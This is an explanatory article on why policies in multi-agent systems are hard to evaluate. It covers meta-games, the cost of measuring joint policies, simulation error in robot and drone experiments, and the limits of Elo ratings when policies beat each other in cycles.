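# Why it is hard to evaluate policies in multi-agent systems

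## What does it mean to evaluate a policy whose score depends on others?

A policy, also called a strategy, is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation. The agent may be a warehouse robot, a poker program or a bidder in an online auction. Evaluating a policy means working out how well an agent will do if it follows the policy, usually to choose among several policies or check whether training has improved one. There is a standard way to do this for an agent that acts alone, but there are many methods and no standard one for agents that act among others. Yan, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response*, described the principled evaluation of such policies as largely an open question.

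### One agent, then two

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. We evaluate a lone agent's policy by its value, the expected sum of the discounted rewards the agent collects as it moves through a series of states. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which an agent moves along a corridor of three cells and earns 1 on reaching the right-hand end. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the value V of always moving right satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.976. From the left-hand cell, the same policy has a value of about 0.857. Always moving left earns nothing,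 so its value is 0. Every other policy can be evaluated in the same way, and in problems of this kind at least one policy is best from every starting state.

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each can follow one of two policies, "keep left" or "keep right". If they choose the same policy, they pass and score 1 each; otherwise they block each other and both score 0. The score of each policy therefore depends on what the other robots do. If a share p of the robots in the building keep left, "keep left" earns p on average and "keep right" earns 1 − p. When p falls below a half, "keep left" goes from being the better policy to the worse one, although neither program has changed. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in their survey *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, treat this dependence as part of what makes something a game: in general, nobody can assess one player's strategy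 without assuming something about the others' choices.

In some games, though, the ranking of policies stays the same whatever the other agent does. Garrido-Merchán's test is to fix the other agent's policy and look at the choice that remains. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each score 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Against a fixed cooperator, defecting scores 5 and cooperating 3. Against a fixed defector, defecting scores 1 and cooperating 0, so defecting is better in both cases. The stag hunt is more like the corridor. Two hunters who hunt stag together score 4 each, a hunter who tries it alone scores 1, and hunting hare scores 3 regardless. Hunting stag is therefore better when the other hunter also hunts stag, but worse when the other hunts hare.

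One policy can score higher than another against every fixed opponent and still do worse once the opponent adapts. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) gives an example in which one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. Whatever the second player chooses, Down gives the first player one point more than Up. But in repeated play, an attentive opponent will answer Down with Left, which gives the first player 2 points a round, and Up with Right, which gives 3. The first player therefore does better by always choosing Up.

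### The terms

A *joint policy*, or strategy profile, consists of one policy for each agent. In the corridor, "both keep left" is one of four joint policies. An agent's *payoff* is the average reward it receives under a given joint policy.

The usual formal model is the *stochastic game*. It has a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step all agents act, their combined actions fix the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives a reward of its own. The two robots become a stochastic game once the model includes their positions and lets them move a cell at a time. Yan and colleagues define the payoff of agent i under joint policy π by averaging its discounted reward over all possible starting states:

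J_i(π) = (1/|X|) · Σ_x E[ Σ_t γ_i^t · r_i(t) | start in x ]

Here X is the set of states, r_i(t) is the reward of agent i at step t, and γ_i is its discount factor. Unlike in the single-agent case, J_i also depends on the parts of π that agent i does not control. If the other agents hold their policies fixed, they become part of the environment, and agent i again faces a single-agent problem. The solution is a *best response*, a policy that maximizes J_i given the other agents' policies, such as keeping left when everyone else keeps left.

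In a *zero-sum* game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. In a *general-sum* game, the payoffs need not add up to zero. Examples include the prisoner's dilemma and the corridor, where the robots' interests coincide completely.

A game is *symmetric* if all agents have the same options and swapping their actions swaps their payoffs. The corridor is symmetric, but the game Bach or Stravinsky is not. In that game, two people choose between two concerts and get nothing if they go separately. If both attend Bach, the first person gets 3 and the second gets 2, and if both attend Stravinsky, these payoffs are reversed. They have the same options, but the payoff from each shared concert depends on which person an agent is.

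A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy, possibly randomized, in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing only its own policy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each throw a third of the time. The corridor has three: both robots keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a coin. The coin-tossing robots score only 0.5 each, but neither can improve on that alone.

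Garrido-Merchán proves that with a single agent, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal policy, and all optimal policies earn the same return. With several agents, equilibria can have different returns, as they do in the corridor. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be poor for every agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3.

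### The meta-game

These definitions suit games small enough to write down. StarCraft, a video game of war and construction, offers about 10^26 actions at every step, according to *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), but the researchers who worked on it trained only hundreds of models. It is therefore far easier to treat each trained policy as a single move in a smaller game, called a *meta-game* or empirical game.

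Building one takes four steps. The evaluator first chooses a set of policies, such as several versions of the Go program AlphaGo, and then has them play one another in every combination, many times over because chance affects each match. Averaging each agent's reward in each combination gives a table of payoffs. Finally, the evaluator analyzes the table like any other game, looking for best responses, equilibria or whatever else the purpose requires. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses this method, building its payoff table by simulating each pair of strategies repeatedly from different starting states.

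Wellman and colleagues apply the procedure to a series of three auctions with three bidders. Their policies are simple hand-written rules, under which a bidder bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value the next item would add to what it already holds. There are 27 joint policies, but the game is symmetric, so only ten are distinct. After 10,000 simulations, the average payoffs to a bidder were as follows.

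| Fractions bid by the other two | Payoff from bidding 0.3 | Payoff from bidding 0.5 | Payoff from bidding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Bidding 0.7 is the worst choice in every row, so a sensible bidder rules it out. That removes the rows in which somebody else bids 0.7, and in the remaining rows 0.3 always beats 0.5. The only equilibrium in deterministic policies is for all three to bid 0.3.

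The evidence for this equilibrium is stronger than the evidence that it is the only one. A bidder who leaves it for 0.5 loses more than 7 points. But the claim that there is no second equilibrium rests on the fourth row, where 0.3 beats 0.5 by only 36.9 to 36.8. If sampling error has reversed the true order, "all bid 0.5" is an equilibrium too. An evaluator can bound the effect of such errors. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves that if each entry in the estimated table is within ε of its true value, an equilibrium of that table is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true one, meaning that no agent can gain more than 2ε by switching. The bound is 2ε because the table may overstate the current policy's score by ε and understate the alternative's by ε.

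Results from a meta-game apply only to the policies in its table, which are nearly always a small part of what an agent could do. Running more simulations of those policies doesn't show how a missing one would perform. In a table containing only rock and scissors, rock would look unbeatable until paper was added. Wellman and colleagues tested one policy missing from their auction's table, a bidder at 0.4. Against two bidders at 0.3, it earned 50.48, just short of the 51.5 it needed to upset the equilibrium. Interpolating between its neighbors in the table had suggested 47.85, a much safer margin. The table contains no information about a bidder at 0.2.

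Evaluation is also harder because training is partly random. Two corridor robots trained together may learn to keep left in one run and keep right in another that starts from a different random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices). Robots from the same run score 1 together, but a robot from one run scores 0 with a robot from the other. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that negotiating agents also settle on different conventions from run to run. To compare training methods, they run each one several times and treat the method as a player that picks one of its trained policies at random. They then rebuild the table many times from resampled seeds, which produces a spread of results instead of a single figure.

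### What the evaluator wants to know

Even with a finished table, an evaluator still has to decide which question to answer. Shoham and colleagues found that researchers on multi-agent learning were pursuing several goals, often without stating which, which made their results hard to compare. Evaluation has the same problem, because someone who asks which policy is best may want a ranking, a prediction of who will win, a worst-case guarantee, or a forecast of what adapting agents will settle on.

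In the stag hunt, a ranking by average payoff depends on how the evaluator weights the opponents. If half of all hunters go for stag, hunting stag earns 2.5 on average and hunting hare earns 3, so hare ranks first. Stag ranks first once stag hunters make up more than two thirds of the population. Evaluators often give all opponents equal weight, which Li and Wellman think is questionable because some opponents matter more than others. They discuss an alternative that measures how far a policy falls short of a best response when everyone else plays an equilibrium. The evaluator must then choose an equilibrium, and the stag hunt has one in which both players hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare.

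If we instead compare the two policies by who wins when they meet, hare beats stag 3 to 1, even though two stag hunters each score more than a hare hunter ever does. Hare also has the better guarantee, since it scores 3 whatever the partner does, while stag can score as little as 1. How much that guarantee matters depends on the partner. Wellman and colleagues point out that outside zero-sum games the worst case is generally not a realistic expectation, because other agents have their own interests. In the stag hunt, a partner who switches from stag to hare to hurt a stag hunter also loses a point.

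The forecast also depends on where the population starts. If hunters copy whatever currently earns more, a population with more than two thirds stag hunters ends up all hunting stag, and one with fewer ends up all hunting hare. Knowing the equilibria is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. Garrido-Merchán observes that game theorists treat an equilibrium as a consistency condition, without claiming that players will reach it, while reinforcement learning researchers tend to treat it as the point that learning should reach. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who take turns switching to their best response never reach the equilibrium, but cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

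In two-player zero-sum games, the purposes of evaluation partly coincide. Li and Wellman accept that distance from equilibrium may be a sufficient measure there, because all equilibria are equally good and interchangeable. But an equilibrium policy's guarantee doesn't predict whether it will win a tournament against predictable humans, which rewards something other than equilibrium play. Random throws in rock-paper-scissors guarantee an even expected result against any opponent, but they win only half of all decided matches, so they would win a nine-round knockout tournament once in 512 attempts on average. Shoham and colleagues cite the championship held in Toronto in October 2005, which drew 495 entrants and was won by a lawyer who professed to read opponents' minds. They remark that the winners of such events are never equilibrium players. They admit that the example is half a joke, and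 they do expect two players, especially computer programs, to drift toward equilibrium if they play each other for long enough.

### Three obstacles

The same difficulties arise whatever the purpose of the evaluation. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) proposes ranking policies by how long a simulated evolutionary process spends on them, and it begins with a list of what makes multi-agent evaluation hard. Yan and colleagues, whose measures follow agents that switch only to best responses, list much the same difficulties when they explain why earlier methods fall short.

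One obstacle is that the number of joint policies and actions grows quickly with the number of agents, and the most interesting applications often have many agents. Two robots with two policies each have four joint policies, and ten such robots have 1,024.

Policies can also beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Omidshafiei and colleagues expect such cycles to occur among trained agents on a much larger scale. Yan and colleagues object to the Elo rating used in chess because it gives each player a single number, which cannot express that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

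The remaining obstacle is the payoffs. Each agent pursues its own reward, which need not be the opposite of any other agent's, and the agents' roles may not be comparable. Omidshafiei and colleagues mention the board game Scotland Yard, in which several detectives hunt one fugitive. A fugitive's policy and a detective's policy never fill the same role, so game results cannot by themselves rank one above the other.

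## How fast does the number of joint policies grow, and what does measuring them cost?

The total number of runs needed to fill in a payoff table is the number of joint policies multiplied by the number of runs per joint policy. The number of joint policies depends on how many agents there are and how many policies each could follow.

### Policies for one agent

A deterministic policy names one action for every state. An agent with |A| actions and |X| states makes |X| separate choices with |A| options each, so it has |A|^|X| possible policies. Four actions and ten states give 4^10 = 1,048,576 policies. Yan and colleagues print this formula with the base and the exponent swapped, which would give only 10,000. With one state and two actions, there are two policies, but the swapped formula gives 1^2 = 1. Their argument still holds because it requires only that the number of policies be finite.

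Other agents increase the number of possible policies, because an agent may have to react to their positions. Suppose a robot can stand on any of ten cells and has four actions to choose from. If it also takes account of the position of one other robot, it faces 10 × 10 = 100 states and has 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60, deterministic policies. If policies can choose actions at random, there are infinitely many even with a single state.

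Building the meta-game from a handful of trained candidates removes this growth in policies per agent, but it leaves the growth in combinations.

### Joint policies

If each of N agents has k candidate policies, there are k^N joint policies. Ten warehouse robots with five candidates each have 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint policies. Doubling the number of candidates per robot multiplies the total by 1,024, while doubling the number of robots squares it, to about 95 trillion. Retraining also adds candidates. If the evaluator trains each of the five policies four times to account for randomness in training, each robot has 20 candidates and there are about 10 trillion joint policies.

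This growth led to a dispute over whether α-Rank is tractable. Omidshafiei and colleagues described it as tractable because its running time is polynomial in the number of joint policies. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020) objected in *α^α-Rank* that an evaluator starts with only a list of N × k policies and a simulator, and has to run the simulator on every combination to produce the table of joint policies. The work grows exponentially with the length of the list, which has 50 entries in the warehouse example. Yang and colleagues' own method handled up to 2^25 joint policies (about 33 million), the number that 25 agents with only two policies each would produce.

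Yan and colleagues cite two papers on multi-robot systems for this obstacle, both by three of their own authors. Both papers study reach-avoid games, in which attackers try to reach a region and defenders try to catch them first, and neither evaluates learned policies. *Reach-Avoid Games with Two Defenders and One Attacker* (Yan, Shi and Zhong, 2019) determines exactly which starting positions let the defenders guarantee a capture. The usual numerical approach divides space into a grid and computes a value for every combination of positions. With 100 grid points per coordinate, two players on a plane need 10^8 values and eleven players need 10^44.

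A team of n pursuers can send any of 2^n − 1 groups after an evader, so five pursuers can form 31 groups and twenty can form more than a million. *Task Assignment for Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games in Convex Domains via Analytical Barriers* (Yan, Shi and Zhong, 2019) proves that if a group of three or more can guarantee a capture, some pair within it can too. Only single pursuers and pairs then matter, which leaves 15 groups for five pursuers and 210 for twenty. The paper illustrates the result with one simulated game, in which five pursuers can guarantee the capture of three out of six evaders. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the players are points that turn instantly and that every pursuer is faster than every evader.

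Robot football teams can also avoid checking every combination. Each robot in the B-Human team repeatedly works out which teammate should take which position on the field. According to *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026), the program used to check every possible assignment, which was fast enough for six field players (720 assignments). With ten players there are 3,628,800 assignments, and one decision took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, too slow for robots that update their decisions 60 times a second. A standard algorithm now finds the same answer about 7,000 times faster, because the quality of an assignment depends only on how far each robot has to move. People evaluating trained policies usually have no comparable formula for calculating a team's payoff from facts about its members.

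### Repeated runs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs per joint policy that is always enough to average out chance, provided that the runs are independent and the payoff lies between 0 and 1. If μ is the true payoff and m is the average of n runs, then

P(|m − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

To keep the chance of an error of ε or more below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

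n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05. The formula gives ln(40) / 0.005 ≈ 737.8, so 738 runs are enough.

Each run produces a payoff for all ten warehouse robots at once. Even so, running each of the 9,765,625 joint policies 738 times requires about 7.2 billion runs. At one minute per run, this would take a single team about 13,700 years of continuous work, or 137,000 years of robot time.

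Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative number of runs because it doesn't depend on how the outcomes vary. If each run either succeeds or fails, the usual normal approximation gives about 385 runs when the success rate is 50% and about 73 when it is 95%. These smaller samples would shorten the warehouse study to some thousands of years. Halving the permitted error, however, quadruples the number of runs.

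The 95% confidence also applies to each payoff separately, so up to 5% of the table's nearly 98 million payoffs (ten for each joint policy) could be off by more than 0.05. The 2ε bound on equilibria of an estimated table holds only if every entry is within ε at the same time. Dividing the permitted 5% risk among all the entries raises the requirement to 4,418 runs per joint policy. This is only six times the number needed for a single payoff, because n depends on the logarithm of δ. The increase is a much smaller problem than the number of joint policies.

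### When robots are interchangeable

If the ten robots are identical, it doesn't matter which of them follows which policy. The evaluator needs to know only how many robots follow each one. To count the possibilities, draw the ten robots as ten stars in a row and insert four bars to divide them into five groups, one for each policy. Every arrangement of the 14 symbols describes one combination, and choosing the places of the four bars fixes the arrangement. For N robots and k policies, the number of combinations is therefore

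C(N + k − 1, k − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the warehouse this is C(14, 4) = 1,001. The same formula explains why the auction with three bidders and three bidding rules had only ten distinct joint policies out of 27.

At one minute per run and 738 runs per combination, measuring 1,001 combinations takes about 739,000 minutes, or 17 months. The number of combinations grows much more slowly when identical robots are treated as interchangeable. A hundred such robots, each using one of five policies, have about 4.6 million combinations, compared with 5^100, or about 8 × 10^69, if we count each robot separately.

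The shortcut fails when swapping two robots' policies does more than swap their payoffs. For example, a robot with a weaker motor may do badly with a policy that suits the others. If five robots are of one model and five of another, the evaluator has to count the combinations for each group separately and multiply, which gives 126 × 126 = 15,876. Roles have a similar effect, so a team with one goalkeeper and nine interchangeable field players has 5 × 715 = 3,575 combinations. If all ten robots differ in hardware or role, the count returns to 9,765,625.

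An evaluator can sometimes design an experiment to preserve the symmetry. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced drones of the same design, each weighing between 217 and 223 grams, and started them all at the same distance from the first gate.

### What robot experiments have covered

Experiments with physical robots are tiny by these standards. One of the more systematic, *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2025), compared four versions of a two-robot football team, each trained with different simulator settings, on two tasks with three starting arrangements each. Each case was run ten times, for a total of 240 trials, about a third of the number Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single joint policy.

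The 95% confidence intervals are as wide as ±0.4. In one arrangement with a defender, the main version scored in 50% of trials and another in 40%, but ten trials are too few to establish a difference. Some of the intervals are also too narrow. A version that scored in all ten trials has an interval of ±0.0, but a team with a true success rate of 75% would score in all ten about once in every 18 sets of ten trials. The experiment didn't include teams that combined robots from different versions.

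In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained four drone-racing policies and raced every pair. In simulation, each of the six pairs flew 50 races on each of four track layouts, for a total of 1,200 races. With physical drones, each pair flew three races on one track, and one pair flew three more on a harder track. By Hoeffding's inequality, 50 races are enough to estimate a win rate to within about 0.19 with 95% confidence, but three races only to within 0.78. They did not test races with more than two drones.

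Geles and colleagues raced up to four physical drones. They took four snapshots from each of five training methods, for a total of 20 policies. These make 8,855 different line-ups of four if a policy can appear more than once in a race. The team sampled 1,000 line-ups and simulated each one 64 times with different starting positions. For races of up to eight drones, they tested only copies of the same policy against each other. There would have been 2.2 million mixed line-ups of eight.

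Their physical program consisted of 18 races with two to four drones, and nine of those races were against a human champion. All the autonomous drones flew policies from the same training method, so the physical races did not test the five methods against one another. Results from smaller races could not have filled the gaps either. In simulated races against its own copies, their best method completed about 90% of the course with four drones but only 56% with eight. Policies trained to fly alone were the fastest, but when four of them raced, they collided at the first gate 85% of the time.

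B-Human won all 24 of its competitive matches in 2026, with three or five robots a side, in roughly nine hours of play. If its opponents were a random sample from a larger pool, this record would put B-Human's win rate against that pool above 88% with 95% confidence. So a few trials can help answer whether B-Human is better than its rivals. But the matches compared whole teams, so they do not separate the contributions of the passing, the positioning and the faster walk. Hasselbring and colleagues credit both the team's existing software and its new walking and kicking skills, and report no matches with either removed. The team played eleven against eleven only in two demonstration matches.

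Even in simulation, researchers often test against very few opponents. *R2D-RL* (2026), a software environment for training simulated football teams of up to eleven players, currently offers only one fixed opposing program, so a team trained there may do well against that program but badly against others.

### What simulation saves and what error it adds

Simulation saves time and prevents damage to robots. The 64,000 simulated drone races would have taken only about 12 days of continuous flying on real drones, at 16 seconds a race. But most of the races flown by the policies trained alone ended in a crash, and a crash at over 70 kilometers an hour can destroy a drone.

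Faster simulation doesn't overcome exponential growth. If a simulator ran the warehouse 1,000 times faster than real time, measuring the 1,001 combinations of identical robots would take about 12 hours, but the full table for ten different robots would still take nearly 14 years. Each additional robot makes that table five times larger, so a thousandfold speedup allows for only four more robots. Running many simulators in parallel has the same limitation, which is why some methods try to avoid measuring every combination.

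Simulation also introduces an error that more runs don't reduce, because the simulator's payoffs may be wrong. If they are wrong by up to b and sampling error is at most ε, each entry in the table may be off by up to ε + b. An equilibrium of that table is then only guaranteed to be a 2(ε + b)-equilibrium of the real game. With ε = 0.05, b = 0.1 and payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent could gain up to 0.3 by switching policies.

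A simulator can rank policies wrongly if its errors affect some policies' payoffs more than others. Labiosa and Hanna tested their football teams in a detailed physics simulator and on physical robots. In one arrangement with a defender, a version trained without random variation in how the ball bounces off a robot scored in 89% of simulated trials, against 79% for the main version. On the physical robots, that version scored in three trials out of ten, while the main version scored in all ten.

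A more detailed simulator isn't always better. Labiosa and Hanna trained their teams in a much cruder simulator that ran 30 times as fast as the detailed one, and they deliberately made some of its features unrealistic, including the size of the robots. When the robots were a realistic size, training produced less teamwork, and the resulting team usually did worse on the physical field. A simulator that is good for training policies may therefore be poor for evaluating them.

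With several agents, a mistake about one policy can also make the measurements of the others wrong. The best policy of Pasumarti and colleagues won 66% of its simulated races against one rival on the track they later built, but the two policies drew all three of their physical races. If the true win rate had been 66%, three races without a win would happen only about 4% of the time, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the draws. The rival had transferred badly from simulation and flew in ways that the better policy had never encountered. The better policy crashed in all three races, twice while clearly in the lead.

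Simulated and physical results can also agree. The drones of Geles and colleagues completed about 90% of the course in simulated races between four copies of the same policy and 91% in the physical version, though the physical figure comes from only three races. Their simulator included the air pushed down by nearby drones, but they call its airflow model "only a very coarse approximation". The physical races tested only drones that fly in a similar way, so they don't check the simulated results for mixed line-ups.

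## What goes wrong with a single rating when policies beat each other in cycles?

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo proposed for chess in 1961, gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. It has since spread to other sports, video games and the training of game-playing programs. If players i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the predicted probability that i beats j is

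p̂_ij = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After a match, player i's rating changes by

K · (S − p̂_ij)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K (usually 16 or 32) sets the size of the steps. Player j's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K = 32, a favorite who leads by 200 points gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing.

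*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that if everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins matches the actual number. In rock-paper-scissors, each throw wins one of its two pairings, so all three have the same number of wins and end up with the same rating. Elo therefore predicts that every match is even, although paper always beats rock, and recording more matches doesn't improve the prediction.

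### When Elo fits

Elo's assumption is easiest to see in odds. A player who wins two thirds of the time has odds of 2 to 1. Under Elo, odds multiply along a chain: if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that some set of Elo ratings reproduces all the win rates exactly if, and only if, every three players i, j and k satisfy

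log(p_ij / p_ji) + log(p_jk / p_kj) + log(p_ki / p_ik) = 0

where p_ij is the true probability that i beats j. In the chain above, the sum is log 2 + log 3 − log 6, which is zero. In a cycle, each player is the favorite against the next, so all three terms are positive and the sum cannot be zero. No set of Elo ratings can fit a cycle, however weak the cycle is.

### A cycle among Go programs

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* found such a cycle in match results from the development of AlphaGo. The full program combines a value network, which estimates who is winning, a policy network, which suggests moves, and rollouts, which are quick simulated games. Its developers also tested versions without some of these parts. The seven versions in the data formed no cycle among themselves, but adding Zen, an older commercial program, created one. The version with only the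 value network usually beat the version with only the policy network, the policy-only version always beat Zen, and Zen usually beat the value-only version.

Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to all eight programs and compared the predictions with the results. The last column comes from an extension of Elo described below.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
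|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings, and fitting it to these three programs alone would not help. If each pair played equally often, the policy version would win 65% of its matches, the value version 55% and Zen 30%. Elo ratings have to match those totals, so the policy version would rank first because of its perfect record against Zen. Elo would then give it a 57% chance of beating the value version, which actually beats it 70% of the time.

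The least certain result in the cycle is Zen's 60% win rate against the value version. *A Generalised Method* reports between 63 and 133 games for several pairings of AlphaGo versions. If Zen and the value version played 63 games, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, and Zen might not be the favorite. With 133 games, the margin would be about 8 points.

When win rates don't fit Elo, the ratings also depend on who plays whom. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that any fixed schedule that links all the players, directly or through others, leads to one final set of ratings. But different schedules can lead to different final ratings unless the win rates satisfy the log-odds condition. Their proof uses schedules in which only some pairs meet. In the Go cycle, an organizer could put any of the three players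 first, without changing how any of them plays, by choosing which match to leave out. If the value version and Zen never play each other, the value version finishes first. Leaving out the match between the value and policy versions puts the policy version first, and leaving out the match between the policy version and Zen puts Zen first.

This is also a practical concern because rating systems often pair players of similar strength. The ratings determine the schedule, which in turn affects the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this feedback explains why other researchers found that ratings may never settle under such matchmaking.

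### Separating the transitive part from the cyclic part

Any table of win rates, once converted to log-odds, can be split uniquely into a part that ratings can express and a part that they cannot. Each player's rating is the average of its log-odds of beating every player, counting zero for itself. The differences between these ratings form the *transitive part* of the table. The remainder is the *cyclic part*, which averages to zero for every player. This method comes from combinatorial Hodge theory.

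With three players, the cyclic part of each link is the sum of the log-odds around the triangle, divided by three. A certain win has infinite log-odds, so this example assumes that the policy version beats Zen 98% of the time. In natural logarithms, the three links of the Go cycle are 0.85 (value over policy), 3.89 (policy over Zen) and 0.41 (Zen over value). They add up to 5.14, so the cyclic part is 1.71 per link. Subtracting it from each link leaves transitive parts of −0.87, 2.18 and −1.31. Elo picked the wrong favorite in the two pairings with negative values. On the transitive part alone, the value version would beat the policy version only 30% of the time.

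Hamilton and colleagues use the split to measure how cyclic a game is. They add 1 to the sizes of the cyclic and transitive parts, divide the first by the second, and call a game effectively intransitive if the result is above 1. For the Go cycle with the 98% assumption, it is 1.08. But assuming 95% gives 1.19 and 99.9% gives 0.93, so whether the game counts as intransitive depends on how the evaluator treats a perfect record. The measure also needs a lot of data. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors, it took more than 1,000 games per pair to settle close to its true value.

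*Multidimensional Elo*, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, keeps the ordinary rating and adds an approximation of the cyclic part. In its simplest form, each player i has a rating r_i and two further numbers, a_i and b_i. The predicted log-odds that i beats j are

r_i − r_j + a_i·b_j − b_i·a_j

Here the ratings are on the natural log-odds scale, without the factor of 400. The two extra numbers are the coordinates of a point on a plane. Rock-paper-scissors can be represented by giving all three throws the same rating and spacing their points equally around a circle. Each throw is then the favorite against the next one around the circle. Moving the points farther from the center moves the predicted win probabilities farther from 50%.

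On the eight Go programs, multidimensional Elo cut the error from 0.85 to 0.35. The error is the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and actual win rates, so the typical miss fell from about 11 percentage points to about 5. It also picked all three favorites correctly in the Go cycle. But this is weak evidence that it predicts new results well, because a model with 24 parameters, three per program, should come close to the win rates of the 28 pairs it was fitted to.

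### When the simpler rating predicts better

A harder test is to predict each match before seeing its result. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, did this with records from seven games, including chess, tennis and StarCraft, and from a site where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. They first tested whether fixed Elo ratings could have produced the results, and rejected this for all eight datasets. This doesn't show that all eight contain cycles, because results can depart from Elo in other ways, and with so many matches even a slight departure is detectable.

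Elo still predicted tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft matches better than a multidimensional version did, as measured by average log loss. Lower log loss is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. In tennis, Elo scored 0.624 and the multidimensional version 0.637. A method that used each pair's past win rate scored 0.682, little better than always predicting 50%.

Tang and colleagues explain this by dividing a model's loss into two parts. One is the loss that the best possible version of the model would have had on the same matches. The other, called *regret*, is the extra loss from learning that version along the way. A richer model has a lower best loss but takes more data to learn. The tennis records cover 7,245 players with an average of 52 matches each, and most pairs never met, so there was little data on who did unusually well against whom. For Elo, they prove that the average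 regret shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the number of players divided by the number of matches. The proof holds even if the players' skills change and the results don't fit Elo.

With more matches per player, the richer models can outperform Elo. The Hearthstone data cover only 27 types of deck, with over 4,600 games each on average, and the multidimensional version scored 0.685 against Elo's 0.690 (lower is better). But plenty of data isn't enough by itself. The 129 chatbots had about 23,000 comparisons each, and Elo was still very slightly ahead, at 0.6607 against 0.6611, presumably because the results contained little that Elo could not express. A meta-game of a few dozen trained policies, with hundreds of simulated matches per pair, resembles Hearthstone more than tennis, so an evaluator has enough data to look for cycles.

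### Transitive results that Elo still gets wrong

Even without cycles, Elo can put the wrong player first. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, distinguish two assumptions. Results are *transitive* if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, where "beats" means "wins more than half the time". They are *additive* if the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C, as Elo assumes. Additivity is the stronger assumption, so results can be transitive without being additive.

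In an example like the one Tang and colleagues give, Ann beats Bob and Cat 55% of the time each, and Bob beats Cat 95% of the time. The order is clearly Ann, Bob, Cat. But if all pairs play equally often, Ann wins 55% of her matches and Bob wins 70% of his. Tang and colleagues prove that Elo always ranks players by their average win rate under such a schedule, so it puts Bob first. It also predicts that Bob will beat Ann 61% of the time, when he actually wins only 45% of their matches.

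Whether this is a mistake depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Bob is the better choice for winning the most matches against this group, while Ann is the better choice against an opponent who could be anyone in it. Either way, Elo's prediction for a match between Ann and Bob is wrong.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. When the game is transitive, the predicted log-odds that i beats j are

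v_i · v_j · (u_i − u_j)

The stronger player is always the favorite, and consistency determines by how much. Ann gets a high strength and a low consistency, so she beats everyone, but only narrowly. The model can also represent a cycle if consistency, v, can be negative for some players. In a test on a range of payoff tables from games played by computers, 20% of the results were hidden and predicted from the rest. On average, the model predicted them better than both Elo and multidimensional Elo, while using fewer numbers per player than the latter. On tables of pure noise, though, adding more numbers per player made the predictions worse.

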